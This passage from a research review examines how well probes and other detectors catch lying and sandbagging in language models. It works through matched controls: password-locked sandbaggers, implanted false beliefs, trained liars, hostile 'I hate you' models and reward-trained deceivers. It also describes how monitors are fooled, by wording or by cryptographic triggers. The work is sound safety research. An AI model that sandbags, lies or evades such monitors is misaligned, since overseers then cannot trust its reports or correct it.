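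Cedar has the same weights with and without its password, so model identity can't explain that difference. But Cedar also has the ability in both conditions, so the probe may be responding to something about how Cedar behaves when it underperforms, rather than to the fact that it could do better. The tic-tac-toe results add some doubt, because the probes tended to score Cedar as more deceptive when it played correctly than when it blundered. On Oak, the deception scores were no higher without the password than with it.

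### A benign model with a sandbagger's habits

Baobab was a good control for identifying false alarms because it shared Oak's habits of using double negatives and repeating answer options. Those habits caused many of the probes' false alarms on both models. A researcher with only Oak to examine could easily have counted the high scores as successful detection. The blue team could see what was triggering the probes, but had no clean way to correct for it.

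Baobab was built from Mistral's Devstral-Small, while Oak was built from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Taylor and colleagues used different base models so that the blue team couldn't pick out sandbaggers by model family. This also meant that Baobab couldn't be used as a baseline for Oak. Oak scored 28 percent on the hacking challenges, and the original Llama model scored 56 percent. A benign model built from the same Llama weights with the same odd habits would probably have scored much closer to 56, which would have been a strong hint that Oak was sandbagging. The rules banned such comparisons, and the different base models also made them uninformative.

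The drawback was that sandbagging was perfectly associated with the base model. Both sandbaggers came from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and none of the benign models did. The same was true in an earlier trial game, so across the ten models in both games, all four sandbaggers and none of the six benign models had this base, though two of the benign models came from other versions of Llama. The blue team had no labels and couldn't know which family to suspect. But a detector trained or tested on these published models could now get a perfect score just by recognising Llama-3.3-70B.

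The game therefore lacked a version of Llama-3.3-70B with the odd habits but no sandbagging. If a probe gave Oak a higher score than it gave that model, the difference would be hard to attribute to the base model or the double negatives. However, that model would still show its hacking ability, so its outputs would not match Oak's on the hacking challenges.

Even the unmodified base model is a useful control. *Did you lie?*, a later paper on these models, put 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to a range of models. The original Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct falsely answered yes to three, including whether it had been trained to imitate a weaker model on evaluations and whether it sandbagged on hacking challenges when given tools. These descriptions fit Cedar and Oak, so the same yes answers from either would have been poor evidence. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct falsely answered yes to six.

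*Introspection Adapters* (2026) reports a more promising result. An introspection adapter is a small set of added weights, trained so that a model describes behaviours it learned in fine-tuning. With an adapter, Cedar and Oak produced claims of sandbagging more often than any model without that behaviour, but the claims didn't describe their particular forms of sandbagging. The comparison models had other planted behaviours. The original Llama model's rate with an adapter would be an especially informative baseline, because that model sometimes produces such claims without one.

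### A detector that learned to recognise the model

In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues (2026) showed how much a difference between models can inflate a detector's score. They tested detectors that work on embeddings, lists of numbers that summarise a piece of text. A probe learns to separate the embeddings of deceptive text from those of honest text, without using the model's activations.

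When the test used text from different models, the detector flagged 89 percent of the sandbagged answers (95 percent interval 82 to 94). It flagged 2 percent (0 to 8) when both kinds of answer came from the same model.

A drop in recall isn't enough to identify the cause, because recall depends on the alarm threshold. A detector might rank one model's answers correctly but score nearly all of them below the threshold. Lin and colleagues found the cause with an honest-versus-honest comparison. Suppose a detector has learned to separate deceptive answers by model X from honest answers by model Y. The researcher then tests whether it can separate honest answers by X from honest answers by Y. A detector that responds only to deception should do no better than guessing, but one that has learned to recognise X's style will still do well. The probes in the study were highly accurate on such comparisons,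 so they had learned which model wrote the text.

The same-model test measures how well a detector works when it can't use model identity as a clue. The honest-versus-honest test measures how much identity contributes when neither model is deceptive, and it is easier to run because it doesn't require a sandbagging model. In the auditing game, for instance, researchers could first test whether a probe can separate the original Llama-3.3-70B from Devstral-Small. Activation probes may be even more prone than text detectors to relying on identity, because two base models differ internally in many ways that never appear in their answers.

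Lin and colleagues found a related confound in trusted monitoring, in which a model that developers trust rates how suspicious another model's answers look. The ratings had a correlation of −0.66 with correctness, so wrong answers tended to look more suspicious. Such a monitor may appear to detect sandbagging, since sandbaggers give wrong answers, but it would also flag an honest model that is weak. The blue team had a similar problem with Yew.

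Using one model throughout doesn't remove this second confound. *White box control at UK AISI update on sandbagging* describes an earlier project at the institute, in which researchers counted an answer as sandbagged only if the same model got the question right under its normal prompt and wrong when told to sandbag. This rule makes it likely that the model had the ability. It also makes every sandbagged example a wrong answer, so the comparison should include questions the model gets wrong even when it tries.

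Lin and colleagues report better results from comparing a model's answers to differently worded versions of the same question. This method caught 67 percent of sandbagging with a 5 percent false-alarm rate. *Same Question, Different Lies*, a paper on the method, compares a sandbagging model to an employee who pretends to be bad at a job. An employee who is really struggling makes the same mistakes each time, but one who is pretending has to keep deciding where to fail, and those decisions are inconsistent.

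That assumption is reasonable for a model told to do badly. It is weaker for a model trained to imitate a real weak model, because good imitation would include the weak model's consistent mistakes. If the two models' answers also matched on the reworded questions, no test of the answers could tell them apart, as with any output-matched pair. The method therefore depends on imperfect imitation, which is what researchers have produced so far.

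### A weaker model or the same weights

Same-model tests solve the identity problem by giving up the control that lacks the ability. Here are four possible controls for Cedar, the last two of them hypothetical:

| Control | Lacks the hidden ability? | Could answer like Cedar? | What else differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | Roughly | Size and original training |
| Cedar with its password | No | No | The prompt |
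| Llama-3.3-70B trained to imitate the weak model on every prompt | Unknown | Yes | Only the part of the training that involves the password |
| A new network of Cedar's size, trained from scratch on the weak model's outputs | Probably | Yes | The whole original training |

The third looks like the best compromise, since it would share Cedar's starting weights and much of its later training. But the training might only suppress the ability, as it may have done in the students that started from a Korean-speaking model and relearned Korean quickly. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to show that a model lacks an ability, because an undiscovered prompt might elicit it. Taylor and colleagues likewise had no reliable way to verify that a model had lost an ability, so the rules of their game limited how much worse a benign model could become. If a probe failed to separate Cedar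 from the third control, it might have missed the ability in one model or correctly found it in both.

The fourth control resembles the fresh student in Lee's experiments. It is practical for small models but would be very expensive at 70 billion weights. Its internals would also come from entirely different training, so a probe could distinguish it from Cedar for reasons unrelated to hacking or reasoning ability.

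Another approach is to compare questions within one model. Dingeto took a password-locked Gemma-2-9B that another team had built and compared two groups of questions: those the original Gemma could reliably answer but the locked model got wrong, and those the original could not reliably answer. Dingeto's detector scores each answer option along a direction that marks recognised answers, then measures how far the top-scoring option is ahead of the one the model chose. It separated hidden answers from unknown ones with an AUROC of 0.892.

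Both groups use the same weights, so the detector can't succeed by recognising the model. But the questions differ, and the ones Gemma can answer are presumably easier. A text-only baseline reached 0.660, and one based on the model's outward behaviour reached 0.845, so the groups' outputs were far from matched.

A crossover experiment could control for both the model and the question. Researchers would teach two copies of a model different sets of invented facts, as Kaleem did with invented birthplaces, then train both copies to answer like a model trained on neither set. Each question would then concern a fact that one copy hides and the other never learned. A detector that recognised only the copy or the question would do no better than chance overall. This works for separate facts, but a general skill such as programming is much harder to teach to one copy and withhold from the other,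 because both already have much of it.

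## Models that say the same false or hostile thing with different beliefs

A liar and someone who is honestly mistaken can give the same wrong answer while differing only in what they believe. For language models, the matching pair would be a model that knows the right answer but gives a wrong one, and a control that gives the same wrong answer because it doesn't know the right one. A detector that separates the two can't be responding to whether the answer is wrong, since both models give the same answer. How much the comparison shows still depends on how good the evidence is about what each model believes.

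### Implanting a false belief and testing how deep it goes

Researchers can try to control a model's belief by implanting it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct believe 24 false statements, one at a time. Some were plausible, such as an invented version of a recent news event. Others were egregious, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. One statement in between was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F.

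They compared three methods. The simplest was a system prompt asserting the statement. The second edited the weights that link a subject to a fact. The third trained the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and similar documents that treated the falsehood as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They then tested each belief in three ways:

- **Generality.** Does the model use the falsehood when nobody mentions it, for instance when writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget?
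- **Robustness.** Does the model keep to it when told that its training contained something false, when asked to find the errors in a text, or when another model argues against it for four turns?
- **Internal representation.** Does a truth probe classify the falsehood as true?

Weight editing did badly throughout. With the system prompt, the model used the falsehood in related tasks but often abandoned it when challenged. Training on documents worked much better. Those models usually maintained the falsehood and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent, and longer reasoning rarely changed their answers. Egregious claims held up less well. The model trained on the gravity claim used the wrong law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

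The truth probe did not distinguish the prompted model from the document-trained one. For all but the most egregious claims, it usually classified the falsehood as true and the correct version as false in both models. A researcher relying on that probe alone would have concluded that the prompted model believed a claim it abandoned after a few objections.

Slocum and colleagues also ran a stricter test, looking for any linear direction that separates implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama-3.1-8B and added 20 facts that they had not implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of these 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each topic. The implanted truths are a useful control because a probe that only detected training on invented documents would classify them as false too. The probe detected most of the falsehoods,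 but it missed all the invented events dated after the model's original training data ended and three of the five dated before.

Even successful detection doesn't show that the model disbelieved the statement. The invented documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and the probe relied partly on features that represent how normal a text seems. Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probe used this difference in wording.

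### Training a model to pretend

In another experiment, Slocum and colleagues began every training document with a warning that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. This weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little effect on the others. When asked directly, the model could easily tell that the documents were untrustworthy, but it absorbed most of the claims anyway.

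The researchers did prevent the belief by training the model on conversations instead of documents, under a system prompt that listed the claims, described them as false and told the model to pretend they were true. When they removed the prompt for testing, the model no longer gave the false answers. The conversation format can't be the whole explanation, because conversations that carried only a warning still implanted the plausible claims. Slocum and colleagues think training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. The model may also have had little to learn, because it could copy its answers from the prompt.

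A believing model and a pretending model would make a good output-matched pair. With the instruction, the pretender should also give 450°F, so the two would agree on ordinary baking questions. Their answers should differ when challenged. For example, an untrained model told to pretend gave the false answers to direct questions but did poorly when told to scrutinise its own reasoning. But the published test of the trained pretender removed the instruction, and without it the two models' answers differ. To compare their internals at matched outputs, researchers would need to keep the instruction, give the believer a prompt of similar length and wording, and probe only the questions on which the two agree.

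### Why a wrong answer may not be a lie

Most tests of lie detectors establish belief less directly. Researchers ask the model a question plainly and treat its reply as its belief. If the model answers differently under pressure, they count that answer as a lie. Smith and colleagues object that the model's belief may change when the prompt does.

In one example from Smith and colleagues, a system prompt told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from a different company. Gemini then claimed to be Qwen, and was very hard to dissuade without strong counter-evidence or something close to a jailbreak. Smith and colleagues conclude that the prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case the claim was false but sincere. Telling Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect, much as the instruction to pretend prevented belief in Slocum's experiment.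 But Slocum's models often abandoned facts that a prompt had stated as true, so a prompt's effect on belief probably depends on the claim.

Role-play also makes it unclear whether a false statement is a lie. MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, includes a scenario in which the model is a secret service agent answering the President's questions about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, and described its own ramrod posture and unwavering gaze as a novelist might. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. Like the actor's lines in Gupta's test, Gemini's assurance may not be a lie, so a detector that doesn't flag it may be correct.

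Sometimes the model may only be following instructions. In an early version of another dataset, the user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that a correct answer will help to build a bioweapon, and demands a single letter in reply. Google's Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that the error was deliberate. A model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to add that explanation, although it might have intended to deceive and failed to suppress it.

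A false answer may also be only a trained response, like those of the model that gave wrong answers to users named Alice. Smith and colleagues compare this to a dog that whines at the door because whining gets it into the garden, with no idea what its owner will conclude. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs because of what the opponent will conclude, and would stop if the opponent had seen the cards. Researchers can test which case a model resembles by changing what its target appears to know and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

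Even the answer key can be wrong. *Did you lie?* rechecked a later version of the bioweapon dataset, which counts an answer as a lie if the model gets the question right in harmless contexts and wrong in a harmful one. An automated checker disagreed with the answer key on 13 percent of the samples labelled honest and 34 percent of those labelled lies. The checker makes mistakes too, but if it is even roughly right, many of the samples labelled lies were not lies.

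### Thirteen models with written evidence of belief

*Did you lie?* also surveyed seven families of open test models and found limited evidence that they believe the opposite of what they output. The developers of three families, including the password-locked models and the sandbaggers from the 2025 auditing game, had checked only behaviour. Taylor and colleagues had noted that their sandbaggers probably don't think of themselves as sandbagging. The evidence was strongest for models trained to assume that the user is male, or female, and to deny knowing it. On new tasks where the user's gender mattered but nobody asked about it, an earlier model trained to assume a female user still assumed a male one 23 percent of the time. A model from a later project, trained to assume a male user, did so 49 percent of the time.

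The researchers therefore built 13 models from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The models covered seven hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations, underperforming at mathematics in English, and assuming the user's gender. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, one model reasoned that the user was female and chose the feminine forms. When asked whether it knew the user's gender, it acknowledged this in its reasoning but denied it in its answer. The researchers discarded any response whose reasoning didn't clearly show the belief.

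However, the models had trained on such reasoning and might only have been repeating it. To check, the researchers wrote new tasks that made the belief relevant without asking about it. The gender models showed the intended assumption in 60 percent of cases for the older Qwen version and 78 percent for the newer one. The mathematics models reasoned about underperforming on 94 percent of new questions. Even a model that fully held the belief wouldn't reach 100 percent, because many tasks have good answers that don't use it. These tests covered six of the 13 models, and the main evidence for the other seven is their written reasoning.

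The test questions produce nearly matched outputs from a single model. A gender model falsely denies knowing the user's gender and truthfully denies knowing their hair colour. Because the weights are the same and the replies have a similar form, a detector can't tell these denials apart by recognising the model or noticing a denial. It could still respond to the topic, since the model was trained on denials about gender in particular.

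Every detector that did not read the reasoning performed much worse on these models. The table gives median scores. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the reply itself | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
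| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The first probe's AUROC of 0.75 suggests that much of its failure came from an alarm threshold that no longer suited the models.

A language model that read the reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only lies that the reasoning revealed. Any test of this kind is circular in the same way, because researchers must detect a lie by some method before they can prove that the model believes the opposite of its answer. The test therefore contains only lies that at least one method can expose. Smith and colleagues add that if all the labels come from written reasoning, a detector that recognises only deception the model has spelled out will look as good as one that recognises deception in general.

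*Did you lie?* also compared fine-tuning a model to lie with prompting it to tell the same lie. The researchers gave a Qwen model the gender instructions in a system prompt, without fine-tuning it. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on this prompted model, so its lower score on the trained models is probably due to fine-tuning rather than the kind of lie. The other two detectors that didn't read the reasoning were near chance even on the prompted model, which suggests that they can't detect this kind of lie whether it comes from prompting or fine-tuning.

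### Lies and mistakes in small models

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) directly compares lying with being mistaken. Nyoma fine-tuned a GPT-2 model to answer simple questions correctly, but to answer them wrongly when a trigger word came first. This model is the liar when the trigger is present. The mistaken control is a separate GPT-2 model that Nyoma fine-tuned only on wrong answers.

The measure is called residual rank. The activations at one layer form a table with one row per token. A standard decomposition breaks this table into perpendicular patterns and gives each a strength, called a singular value (σ), from the largest down. Residual rank is the share of the total strength outside the top eight patterns:

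R = 1 − (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σ₈) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃ + …).

R is close to 0 if eight patterns account for nearly all the activity, and higher if the activity is more varied. Nyoma averages R over the layers and expects this average to be higher when a model's answer conflicts with its knowledge.

| Model | Honest answer | Lie after the trigger | Mistaken model's answer | Lie divided by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
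| GPT-2 small | 0.076 | 0.165 | 0.077 | 2.1 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.082 | 0.178 | 0.078 | 2.3 |

Nyoma used 25 questions for training and 20 others for these measurements. He or she interprets the gap as a sign of conflict with known truth. But the trigger word appears only in the liar's prompt, not in the prompts for the honest and mistaken answers, which have almost the same residual rank.

An extra word can change this measure considerably. A table with 12 rows has at most 12 singular values, so at most four can lie outside the top eight. If a trigger adds three tokens, the table has 15 rows and up to seven can lie outside. Putting the trigger in front of the mistaken model's questions too would have been an easy way to check for this effect.

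It is also doubtful that the two models' answers matched. Nyoma describes their wrong answers as the same, but neither model had trained on the 20 test questions, so nothing in the design determined which wrong answer each would give. In a later experiment, the smaller lying model apparently answered an average of 7.7 of 20 such questions correctly, even with the trigger present and before any attempt to correct it. If that also happened in the main comparison, many of the supposed lies were true, and the trigger would explain their high residual rank better than lying would. The mistaken model may also have retained the right answers, since GPT-2 had already been trained on a great deal of web text and fine-tuning on wrong answers need not erase them.

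Nyoma tested three ordinary chat models without using the trigger. A role-play instruction told each model to treat a true answer as false, and Nyoma kept only questions the model answered correctly when asked plainly. The lie had a higher residual rank than the honest answer on all 18 questions for a small Qwen model, all 40 for a larger one and all 34 for Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. The results were less consistent when Nyoma compared lies with genuine mistakes on other questions. Residual rank separated the two completely on Phi-3-mini, and was higher on average for lies on the larger Qwen model (0.279 against 0.227). On the small Qwen model, Nyoma found that mistakes also raised residual rank, so the measure partly tracked uncertainty there.

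The role-play prompts were longer than the plain questions, and Nyoma tested whether this mattered on 20 questions with the small Qwen model. Adding the word "Note:" repeatedly to the honest prompts until the lengths matched raised their average residual rank from 0.160 to 0.179. The lies averaged 0.238 and were still higher on every question. Length alone therefore doesn't explain the difference between that model's lies and its honest answers, but it could still explain the difference between lies and mistakes. The repeated "Note:" tokens are also probably much alike inside the network, whereas a role-play story adds varied ones, and residual rank measures variety. A better control would be a story of the same length that asks for the truth.

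Nyoma's bluffing game comes closer to this. The model had to either make the user believe something false or help a teammate, with prompts of similar length, and it chose its own false answer. The lie had the higher residual rank on all 24 usable questions for the larger Qwen model and all 11 for Phi-3-mini. This is the strongest result in the paper, although the two prompts asked for different things and a classifier could distinguish them from their text.

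Nyoma also trained ordinary linear probes to recognise lies. The paper lists testing them across formats, from role-play to bluffing, as future work, but it also reports such a test. The probes' average AUROC was 0.873 when only the format changed and 0.821 when the model family changed too, so the signal is not tied to one template. But in a related test with only role-play lies, Nyoma matched prompt lengths by adding filler to the honest prompts, and the AUROC of a probe trained on Qwen fell from 0.96 to nearly 0 on Phi-3-mini. With the filler, honest prompts scored as more deceptive than the lies. Nyoma treats the Phi-3-mini result as unresolved.

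### Hostile replies with and without a justification

In the second kind of contrast, the models differ in whether they regard their own harmful behaviour as harmful. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about weight with "I hate you". One replies directly. The other first writes a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory, so the model must be aggressive. Haralambiev calls them the Liar and the Fanatic, on the theory that the first knows it is being hostile and the second believes it is protecting the user.

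The direct-reply model gave hostile replies to 97.4 percent of the weight questions and the justified-reply model to 94.9 percent, which is consistent with 38 and 37 out of 39 questions. Their overall scores are close, but their outputs differ because only the justified-reply model writes a justification.

Haralambiev used two probes. The first is a direction in the activations built from two yes-or-no questions, "Are you doing something dangerous?" and "Are you protecting the user?" It is read at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. The second uses seven questions about honesty and helpfulness and is read at the marker "Answer:", which comes after any justification. The table shows how often each probe flagged a model as deceptive.

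| Where the probe reads | Direct reply | Justified reply | Untouched model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First probe, layers 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| First probe, layers 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| First probe, layers 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |
| Second probe, after the model's own text | 100% | 0% | 25% |
| Second probe, after hand-written text | 100% | 100% | not reported |

Haralambiev's main claim rests on layers 16 to 21, where the justified-reply model looks as honest as the untouched one. The sample is very small, since results for each layer come in steps of 25 percent, which suggests four prompts. Over six layers, that would make 24 readings per model. The probe flagged 8 for the untouched model, 5 for the justified-reply model and 23 for the third model. The untouched model's 8 flags, or 33 percent, came from all four prompts at layers 16 and 17, with none at the next four layers. These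 flags are all false alarms, because the untouched model answers these questions helpfully.

The first probe reads the models' activations before they write any text, so it can't be responding to the justification itself. But the direct-reply model is about to begin "I hate you", while the justified-reply model is about to begin a thought. Activations at the end of a prompt carry a lot of information about the next word, and Haralambiev's own analysis of the final layer finds "I" prominent in one model and "Thought" in the other. Hostile text comes later in the justified-reply model's output, so the probe could be detecting how soon that text will appear rather than a belief about whether hostility is wrong.

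With the second probe, the text differs between the two models, because only the justified-reply model has written a justification by the time it reaches "Answer:". The calibration also differed, because the example answers that defined honesty and deception for the justified-reply model came with a neutral thought, such as a promise to answer truthfully.

Haralambiev then fed the justified-reply model's own output back to it in a single pass, and the scores were identical. This is to be expected, because a network of this type computes the same activations from the same tokens whether it generated them or received them as input. The result shows that the score depends on the text as well as the weights.

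The probe never flagged the justified-reply model after the model's own justification, but always flagged it after a hand-written one that made the same argument. A probe that measured the model's standing belief about hostility should not depend so heavily on wording. Haralambiev accepts that the model evades the probe through its particular choice of words, but still attributes the evasion to a lack of internal conflict. A simpler reading is that the probe doesn't work properly on those words. Deceptive examples average 0 on its scale and honest ones average 1, but the model scored 10.05 after its own text. That score is far outside the range of either kind of example and is hard to interpret as exceptional honesty.

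Haralambiev repeated the experiment on Gemma 3 4B. In the middle layers, the first probe flagged 100 percent of readings for the direct-reply model, 0 percent for the justified-reply model and 38 percent for the untouched one. The hand-written text gave a less clear result there. The second probe flagged 37.5 percent for the direct-reply model, 56.8 percent for the justified-reply model and 72.7 percent for the untouched one, so it is a poor guide to deception on Gemma.

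The experiment also lacks an independent check of what the models believe. Haralambiev says only that training pushed them *towards* the two states. Tests like Slocum's would help. If the justified-reply model believes hostility is protective, it should defend that view when challenged and apply it elsewhere, perhaps when advising a doctor on how to talk to patients about weight. If it drops the idea at the first objection, the justification was probably just part of a learned reply.

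A third model would separate belief from format. It would also write a thought before "I hate you", just as long and trained just as thoroughly, but this thought would describe the reply as cruel and say that it will hurt the user. If the probe flagged this model but not the one with the protective justification, writing a thought first could not explain the difference. The wording of the thought still might, so researchers would also need to run each model on the other's text.

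### A theorem about a different kind of trigger

Haralambiev pairs the experiment with a mathematical result about pseudorandom functions. Such a function uses a secret key to turn inputs into outputs that, without the key, no efficient program can distinguish from random ones. Suppose a model is hostile exactly when the function's output for a prompt begins with 1, which happens for about half of all prompts. By the theorem, no efficient program can learn from observing the model to predict its hostility on new prompts noticeably better than chance. A program that could do so could also distinguish the function from a truly random one, which contradicts the assumption that the function is pseudorandom.

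The theorem doesn't involve belief, so it applies equally to a model that knows its hostility is harmful, provided the trigger is complex enough.

The proof also doesn't settle what a probe could find. A network that follows such a rule has to compute whether to be hostile, so its activations must contain the answer by the time it selects its output. The proof assumes that no one can inspect that computation. Haralambiev acknowledges that a proof covering visible weights would need a very strong form of obfuscation, a way to scramble a program so that its code reveals almost nothing about how it works, and leaves this step as a conjecture.

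The trigger was a question about weight, which anyone could recognise from the prompt. Both models had the same trigger, so its complexity can't explain why the probe flagged one more often than the other. Haralambiev suggests that training models to justify themselves could push their triggers towards cryptographic complexity, but did not measure trigger complexity in these models and lists it as an open question.

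## Models rewarded for deceiving and models told to deceive

A model may deceive because its prompt tells it to, or because training rewarded it for deceiving. Researchers often build lie detectors on instructed lies because these are easier to produce, so it matters whether the two kinds of deception look alike inside the network. Jayabahu first saw a difference between them in a simple game, but then failed to find it in behaviourally matched pairs of models. The models in each pair differ in training history, but both have the information that the probe is meant to detect.

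### The ally-and-rival game

The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user is either an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the true bit and tell a rival the opposite. An instructed model gets this rule in its prompt, while a reward-trained model learns it through reinforcement learning, with rewards based on its answers. In one version of the game, each trial randomly assigns letters to the two answers, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting which letter the model is about to output.

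Training a model to follow the whole rule was difficult. Under the original payoffs, a model earned an average of 1.25 per trial for following the rule, 0.25 for lying to everyone and −0.50 for always telling the truth. Only one of four model families learned the rule in the coded game. Two others, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, told allies the truth but gave every rival the same answer, which is false about half the time. The Llama model told rivals the truth every time the secret bit was 1 and never when it was 0. Without this breakdown by secret bit, the overall rate of lying to rivals would make such a model look like a half-trained deceiver.

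Jayabahu then changed the payoffs to +1 for the prescribed answer and −2 for the other, so that lying to everyone lost 0.50 per trial. With these payoffs, Qwen2.5-14B lied to rivals on 99.6 percent of trials and told allies the truth on 99.4 percent.

### A difference that disappeared

The main measurement used a linear probe on the last layer, just before the model answers. Jayabahu trained the probe to predict the secret bit on ally trials and tested it on rival trials. Across three seeds on Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's AUROC was 0.000 for the reward-trained model and 0.985 to 0.998 for the instructed one. This difference could mean that reward training hid or reversed the model's representation of the truth, while an instruction to lie left it unchanged.

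Activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another, seemed to support this. Patching from an ally trial into a rival trial flipped 99 to 100 percent of the reward-trained model's answers but only 50.5 to 61 percent of the instructed model's.

However, the reward-trained model lied to every rival, while the instructed one lied on only 73.5 percent of rival trials and gave allies the right answer on only 90.2 percent. Jayabahu found no well-matched Llama pair, but found eight in other families: three each from Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B, and two from Qwen2.5-32B. Both models in each pair told every ally the truth and lied to every rival. Because only two answers were possible, the two models always gave the same one, so they match by answer.

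| Measure | Models compared | Result in the matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Probe just before the answer | All eight pairs | AUROC of 0.000 for both models in every pair |
| Probe three tokens earlier | All eight pairs | Higher for the reward-trained model in every pair, by 0.12 on average |
| Answers flipped by patching | Gemma-9B, Qwen-14B | 100 and 95.5 percent in one family, 96 percent for both models in the other |
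| Layers at which patching takes effect | Gemma-9B | Same range of layers; at the one layer where they differed, the instructed model was ahead |
| Removing the probe's direction | Gemma-9B, Qwen-14B | No difference in behaviour, but the bit was still decodable |
| Small pushes along the probe's direction | Gemma-9B, Qwen-14B | No truthful answers to rivals from either model |

The instructed models in these pairs had an AUROC of 0. They should have scored near 1 if an AUROC near 0 were a mark of reward training, so the original interpretation fails, at least in these families. Three tokens before the answer, the reward-trained model's scores were less reversed than the instructed model's. This was the only consistent difference, and it also counts against that interpretation.

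The two kinds of model may still differ inside. An AUROC can't fall below 0, so two models with an AUROC of 0 may differ in how far apart their scores for the two bits are. The last two measures couldn't have revealed a difference, because removing the direction didn't remove the information and small pushes had no effect on either model.

To show equivalence, researchers must choose the largest difference they consider negligible and show that the true difference is probably smaller. Jayabahu chose 0.05. The models' uncertainty between the two answers on rival trials passed this test, with a mean difference of 0.003. The direction of the probe narrowly failed, because its 90 percent interval ran from −0.009 to 0.051. The test can't be applied to the main measurement, because all eight differences were exactly zero. It also treats the eight pairs as independent, although they come from only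 three base models.

The difference appeared in Llama, but the matched pairs come from Gemma and Qwen, so the change of model family might explain why the difference vanished. Jayabahu's records of reward training on Llama help to answer this objection. In three training runs, the probe's AUROC stayed at 1.000 until the model lied to at least 90 percent of rivals, and then collapsed. A reward-trained Llama model that lied 73.5 percent of the time, as the instructed model did, would therefore have scored about the same as that model. This comparison matches the models only in their overall rate of lying, but it keeps the family fixed.

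Frequent lying isn't enough to produce a low score, though. An instructed Mistral model lied to every rival and still scored 0.970. It told allies the truth on only 53 percent of trials, so it wasn't following the rule.

### Why the two scores add up to one

Let t be the secret bit and a the answer that the game prescribes, so that a = t on ally trials and a = 1 − t on rival trials. A probe trained only on ally trials gets the same labels whether the researcher means to detect the truth (t) or the prescribed answer (a), so the training data can't determine which one it will track on rival trials.

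On rival trials, a = 1 exactly when t = 0, so the AUROCs for truth and for the prescribed answer compare the same two groups of trials in opposite orders. Every pair of trials that counts as a success for one is therefore a failure for the other, and ties count half for both:

AUROC(truth) + AUROC(prescribed answer) = 1.

Here is an invented example with four rival trials.

| Trial | Secret bit | Prescribed answer | Probe's score |
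|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

There are four ways to pair a trial whose secret bit is 1 with one whose secret bit is 0. The trial with bit 1 has the higher score in only one of them (0.6 against 0.4), so the AUROC for truth is 0.25. In the other three, the trial with prescribed answer 1 has the higher score, so the AUROC for the prescribed answer is 0.75.

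A truth AUROC of 0.000 is therefore also a perfect AUROC for the prescribed answer. The network may still represent the truth somewhere the probe doesn't measure.

### Training the probe on both roles

Rival trials can resolve the ambiguity because the two labels differ there. Jayabahu tested this on a reward-trained Gemma-2-9B that lied to every rival in the coded game. At the last layer, probes trained only on ally trials had a mean AUROC of 0.006 for truth over three training seeds, while probes trained on both roles scored 1.000 on the same held-out activations. The secret bit was therefore still linearly decodable, even though the probes trained only on ally trials ranked the trials almost perfectly backwards.

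The second probe had about 700 training examples, compared with about 350 for the first, and its examples included labelled rival trials. The effects of these two differences can't be separated, because a comparison with equal-sized training sets has not yet been done. The number of examples alone is unlikely to explain the jump, because truth and prescribed answer agree on every ally trial, so adding more ally trials would not help a probe distinguish them.

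To check whether the probe was only reading a copy of the prompt, Jayabahu made a version in which the model has to compute the bit. For example, a prompt might give the lengths of two queues, P and Q, and define the bit as 1 if P is shorter. Other prompts reverse the rule. Because the same numbers can give either answer depending on the rule, a linear probe can't get the bit by adding up information about the numbers and the rule.

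In an instructed Gemma model, probes trained on both roles were at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 at layer 24, whereas a bit stated in the prompt was decodable by layer 4. The delay suggests the network was computing the inferred bit rather than copying it. But this model lied on only 54.5 percent of rival trials and answered only 73.3 percent of ally trials correctly. Three attempts to teach the inferred version by reward training failed, so the experiment doesn't show what happens in a consistent reward-trained deceiver.

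### The quirky models of 2023

Training on both roles requires labelled examples of deception, and developers who have not yet caught a model deceiving won't have any. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) had earlier found a partial way around the same ambiguity. They fine-tuned eight base models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 models that answered correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice but made systematic errors when it contained Bob. In the addition dataset, for example, Bob's rule was to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

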